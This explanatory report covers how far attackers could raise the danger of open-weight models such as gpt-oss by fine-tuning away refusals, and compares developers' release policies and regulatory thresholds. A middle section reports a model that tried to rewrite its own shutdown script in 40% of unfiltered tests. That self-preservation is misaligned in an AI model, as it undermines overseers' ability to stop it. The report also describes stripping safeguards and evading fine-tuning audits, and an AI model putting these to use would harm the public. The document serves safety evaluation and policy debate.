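*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* examines how dangerous a capable attacker could make OpenAI's gpt-oss. The assumed attacker has technical expertise, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, and could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. OpenAI's researchers played this role themselves, using the company's best reinforcement learning methods, and called the process malicious fine-tuning.

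They first trained the model to stop refusing. Afterward, it refused nearly 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity. They did not release any of these models.

OpenAI compared the results with the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers couldn't measure that directly, so most of their tests used harmless questions about the skills involved.

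The released version of a model is a poor guide to what it can do after fine-tuning. On one test about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while experts scored roughly 20%. After malicious fine-tuning, the model outscored the experts. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though researchers had trained it specifically for that. Most of the overall improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and giving the model a browser.

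Malicious fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Fine-tuning slightly raised scores on professional hacking challenges, but the increase could be due to chance. In five simulated computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly.

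An attacker could also let the model try many times. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought that many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### The comparison behind the decision

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on whether an attacker could fine-tune it to the High level and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the maliciously fine-tuned models did not reach High.

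For the second question, the researchers tested three other open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored about as well as the released gpt-oss without a browser. The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable model. In tests with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, it scored about three to five percentage points above DeepSeek R1 when both could browse the web.

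The researchers did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. A fairer comparison might have shown that gpt-oss adds even less risk. But they may also have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try teaching the model the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

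To check whether the filtering had worked, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The filtering therefore had no clear effect, unlike the stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of data filtering may matter a great deal.

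### How much could outsiders check?

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of which it classified as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17. By METR's count, OpenAI fully adopted five of the six urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth.

The unresolved one concerned the definition of High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. This matters because the main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold. On OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 had beaten the expert scores in three, falling short only on finding errors in laboratory procedures. A result slightly below o3's was therefore less reassuring than it might sound, though o3 also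 fell short of experts on a newer troubleshooting test.

METR's review had other limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to an earlier draft, though it reports that this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

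The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, and anyone who built on those attackers' work. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publishes the resulting model. Someone else could start from that model, which might already be more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested.

### Have other developers done the same?

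Casper and colleagues identify gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported an adversarial fine-tuning test before release. Their survey mainly covers models from 2025, and developers have since published more about their release decisions.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the company assessed its open-weight model, Inkling. The company asks whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready. It describes robust safety testing, research into separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence, and releases in stages. This goes beyond reporting refusal rates, but robust safety testing doesn't necessarily include training a model to cause harm.

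DeepSeek had a model tested by an outside organization, Concordia AI. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek paid for the work under terms fixed in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself, so it was more independent than METR was with gpt-oss.

People who download a model's weights don't get the provider's outer filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that one model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without these filters and 12% with them. But turning off the filters is a weaker test than malicious fine-tuning, because it leaves the model's own refusals intact.

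### DeepSeek's release levels

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its rules for severe risks. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but will now assess the downloadable and hosted versions of a model separately. It may therefore approve a model for use on its website but not for download.

DeepSeek's rules cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the three resulting levels.

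| Level | The model's rating in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard risk assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyze the remaining risk, apply strict safeguards, test without outer filters, consider a staged release and get approval from the ethics committee |
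| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Show a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and an unacceptable level, and get approval from the committee |

A model that trails the leading models overall can still be L3 in one area, such as cyberattacks, and would need a safety margin there. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

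刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek will test every model intended for download without the outer filters, not just those at L2. This is clearly better than testing the hosted version. The published accounts of the rules do not mention fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals or increase its dangerous abilities, so the rules may still allow DeepSeek to underestimate the worst case.

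The safety margin is also hard for outsiders to check. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers and has not promised to publish its full analysis for L3 models. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, though it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek does promise to keep the people who test a model independent of those who manage its release, and to explain each decision in the document that accompanies the model.

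Defining the levels by comparison with other models creates another weakness. Suppose the strongest open model scores 80 for dangerous ability and DeepSeek's new model scores 85, which makes it L2. If a competitor then publishes a model that scores 90, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and faces fewer conditions, although it is as dangerous as before.

### A stricter proposal

Tse and colleagues wrote a framework in November 2026 for Concordia AI and Z.AI, the company that develops the GLM models. It sorts models into three zones by how much risk would remain after release. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the model's safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should limit access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

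They treat adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary part of the assessment and argue that a developer should set a lower danger threshold for an open model than for a hosted one. A hosted model with a dangerous ability might be acceptable because its provider can detect and stop misuse, but the same model would be too dangerous to publish.

The threshold also depends on how well society can defend itself. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and software developers can fix known flaws. Better defenses could make it safe to publish a model that would have been too dangerous a year earlier. Under the framework, developers weigh these considerations using overall judgment, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

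Unlike DeepSeek's rules, the framework leaves out loss of human control. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. But in Concordia AI's shutdown test, the model interfered with its shutdown script more than three times as often without the provider's filters, and downloaded models would normally run without them. This gives some reason to reconsider, although one test of one model is limited evidence.

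Both documents are voluntary, and Z.AI and DeepSeek have a commercial interest in publishing models, so it will matter whether either company ever withholds a model under its own rules.

### When someone else changes the model

Release rules apply to the original developer, but adapters let other people change the model afterwards. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, including documentation and, for the most capable models, safety testing. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. The main test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

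Refusal removal falls far below that limit. For the same model, training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Suppose a developer pretrained a model on two trillion tokens and someone fine-tunes it on one million:

1,000,000 / 2,000,000,000,000 = 1 / 2,000,000

Fine-tuning a model on a million tokens takes about one two-millionth of the computation used to train it on two trillion. Training an adapter would take even less. Reaching a third of the original computation would require fine-tuning on about 667 billion tokens. But a million tokens is enough for several thousand short examples, far more than several experiments needed to remove most refusals.

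A modifier may not know how much computing the developer used. For this case, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes

6 × 8,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations

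That is about 700,000 times below the lower of the two limits.

The rule suits its main purpose, which is to avoid treating everyone who customizes a model as its developer. But the amount of computing used for a change is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. A limit low enough to cover refusal removal would also cover almost every hospital, company and hobbyist that trains an adapter.

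Regulators could base rules on how a change affects a model's behavior. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest a model after any important change to its training data, training methods, tools or form of release. A similar rule could require anyone who publishes a model with its refusals deliberately removed to test it first. This would be hard to enforce against anonymous publishers, and the rule would need to distinguish deliberate removal from the accidental safety loss that ordinary fine-tuning can cause.

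The United States has no comparable rule for people who modify models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so it is unclear whether open-weight models are covered. Even if they are, early access would help the government test the original model but not the versions that other people make later.

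### What happens after release

Modified models are easy to find. In November 2026 the AI news publication Transformer counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The count may include many copies of one model in different sizes or file formats, and it excludes models whose publishers don't use the tags. It also doesn't measure how many of the models work well or how many people use them for harm.

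The number suggests that Hugging Face does not remove a model simply because it no longer refuses. The platform bans some content, such as sexual material involving children, and lets publishers require users to request access. A stricter policy would hinder researchers who use models without refusals to test safeguards and measure dangerous abilities. It would also affect users who want a model that won't refuse harmless questions.

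A model hub could require users to request access to models that don't refuse harmful requests and have seriously dangerous abilities. This would not affect most small models. It would reduce casual access to the most dangerous ones, though people could still share the files elsewhere.

The original developer can do little at this stage. Tse and colleagues suggest watching public hubs for modified versions and treating misuse of similar hosted models as a clue to what people do with downloaded ones. A developer can also try to mark its model so that others can recognize modified versions, but further training can weaken the marks. None of these methods can detect a copy kept on someone's own computer.

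### The case for openness

Independent researchers need access to weights to check many of a developer's safety claims. Much of the research on refusal directions, backdoors and tamper resistance depended on this access, because researchers had to train the models, edit their weights or read their activations. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. A developer could instead give selected researchers private access, but it would then choose who could examine its work.

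Open weights also let people use AI without sending private data to another company. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of a defense analyst whose computers are not connected to the internet. Companies can adapt a model to a specialized job or a language that large developers neglect, and they can add safety training as well as remove it. Security teams can run a capable model on their own systems to look for flaws.

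Another benefit is competition, because start-ups and universities can build on an open model without paying to train their own. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say China's embrace of open models is helping it close the gap with the United States. Whether that is a benefit depends on the country making the decision, but open models do spread control of the technology across more companies.

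Being unable to recall a released model also has advantages. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, describes worries that proposed Chinese export controls could cut off the models on which many foreign start-ups and research institutions depend. A government could stop future releases, but people would keep the models they had already downloaded, whereas they could lose access to a hosted service overnight.

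### Risk compared with what?

Supporters of openness argue that a developer should count only marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do. If a criminal can download an equally capable model today, withholding another one prevents little harm and gives up the benefits of release. This argument was an important part of the case for releasing gpt-oss.

The argument that a model adds little risk beyond existing open models is sound for a single release, but it can fail over a series of them. Suppose the strongest open model scores 80 on some measure of danger and the unacceptable level is 100. Developers then release seven more models, each scoring three points higher than the last. Each developer can truthfully claim to have added little risk, yet the seventh model scores 101. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns about this problem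 and recommends considering absolute risk as well as added risk.

For a fair comparison, a developer that removes the refusals from its own model should also remove them from its competitors' models and give all the models similar tools. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

A developer should ask how dangerous the model could be after fine-tuning and how much risk its release would add to that from models already available. If the fine-tuned model is well below the unacceptable level of danger, the benefits of openness will usually outweigh the added risk. If it is above that level, the existence of a similar model weakens the case for withholding it but does not make release safe. A second dangerous model might be cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or better at the one step where attackers usually fail.

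### Options between open and closed

Developers can also choose forms of access between full release and complete secrecy.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Run, study and change the model privately | Only future versions | Nobody can undo it |
| Staged release | Test the model first, then download it later | Everything until the weights are published | The last stage is as permanent as a full release |
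| Hosted fine-tuning | Customize the model through the provider | Training data, outer filters and accounts | Screening can miss harmful training |
| Weights withheld, prompts only | Use the model as the provider offers it | Outer filters and accounts | Outsiders get little chance to study or adapt the model |

In a staged release, the developer can learn about problems while it can still act on them. Z.AI used this approach for GLM-5.3 because of concerns about misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, approved security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay can also give defenders time to find and fix software flaws before attackers have the model.

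A staged release is useful only if the developer is willing to halt it. The early stages should include testers who fine-tune the model to cause harm, because months of ordinary use on a company's servers would reveal little about how the model behaves once someone removes its refusals.

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers much of the benefit of customization without releasing the weights. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that could screen fine-tuning jobs for the provider. The agent compares the model before and after training, inspects the training data and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Its developers tested it on eight harmful fine-tuned models, including one whose training data was only 1% harmful, and five harmless ones. Five harmless models are too few to show how often the agent would wrongly flag honest customers.

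Experiments by Wang's and Clarke's teams showed that training data can also be designed to pass such checks. A provider that discovers the problem later can still shut the model down, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. However, the provider's customers have to trust it with their data and can't inspect the model themselves.

Withholding the weights gives the developer the most control, but doesn't prevent all misuse. People can still try jailbreak prompts, and anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune them like those of any open model. Withholding makes most sense when the fine-tuned model would give attackers serious help that they couldn't get elsewhere. Because a release can't be undone, withholding also lets the developer reconsider later as defenses improve.
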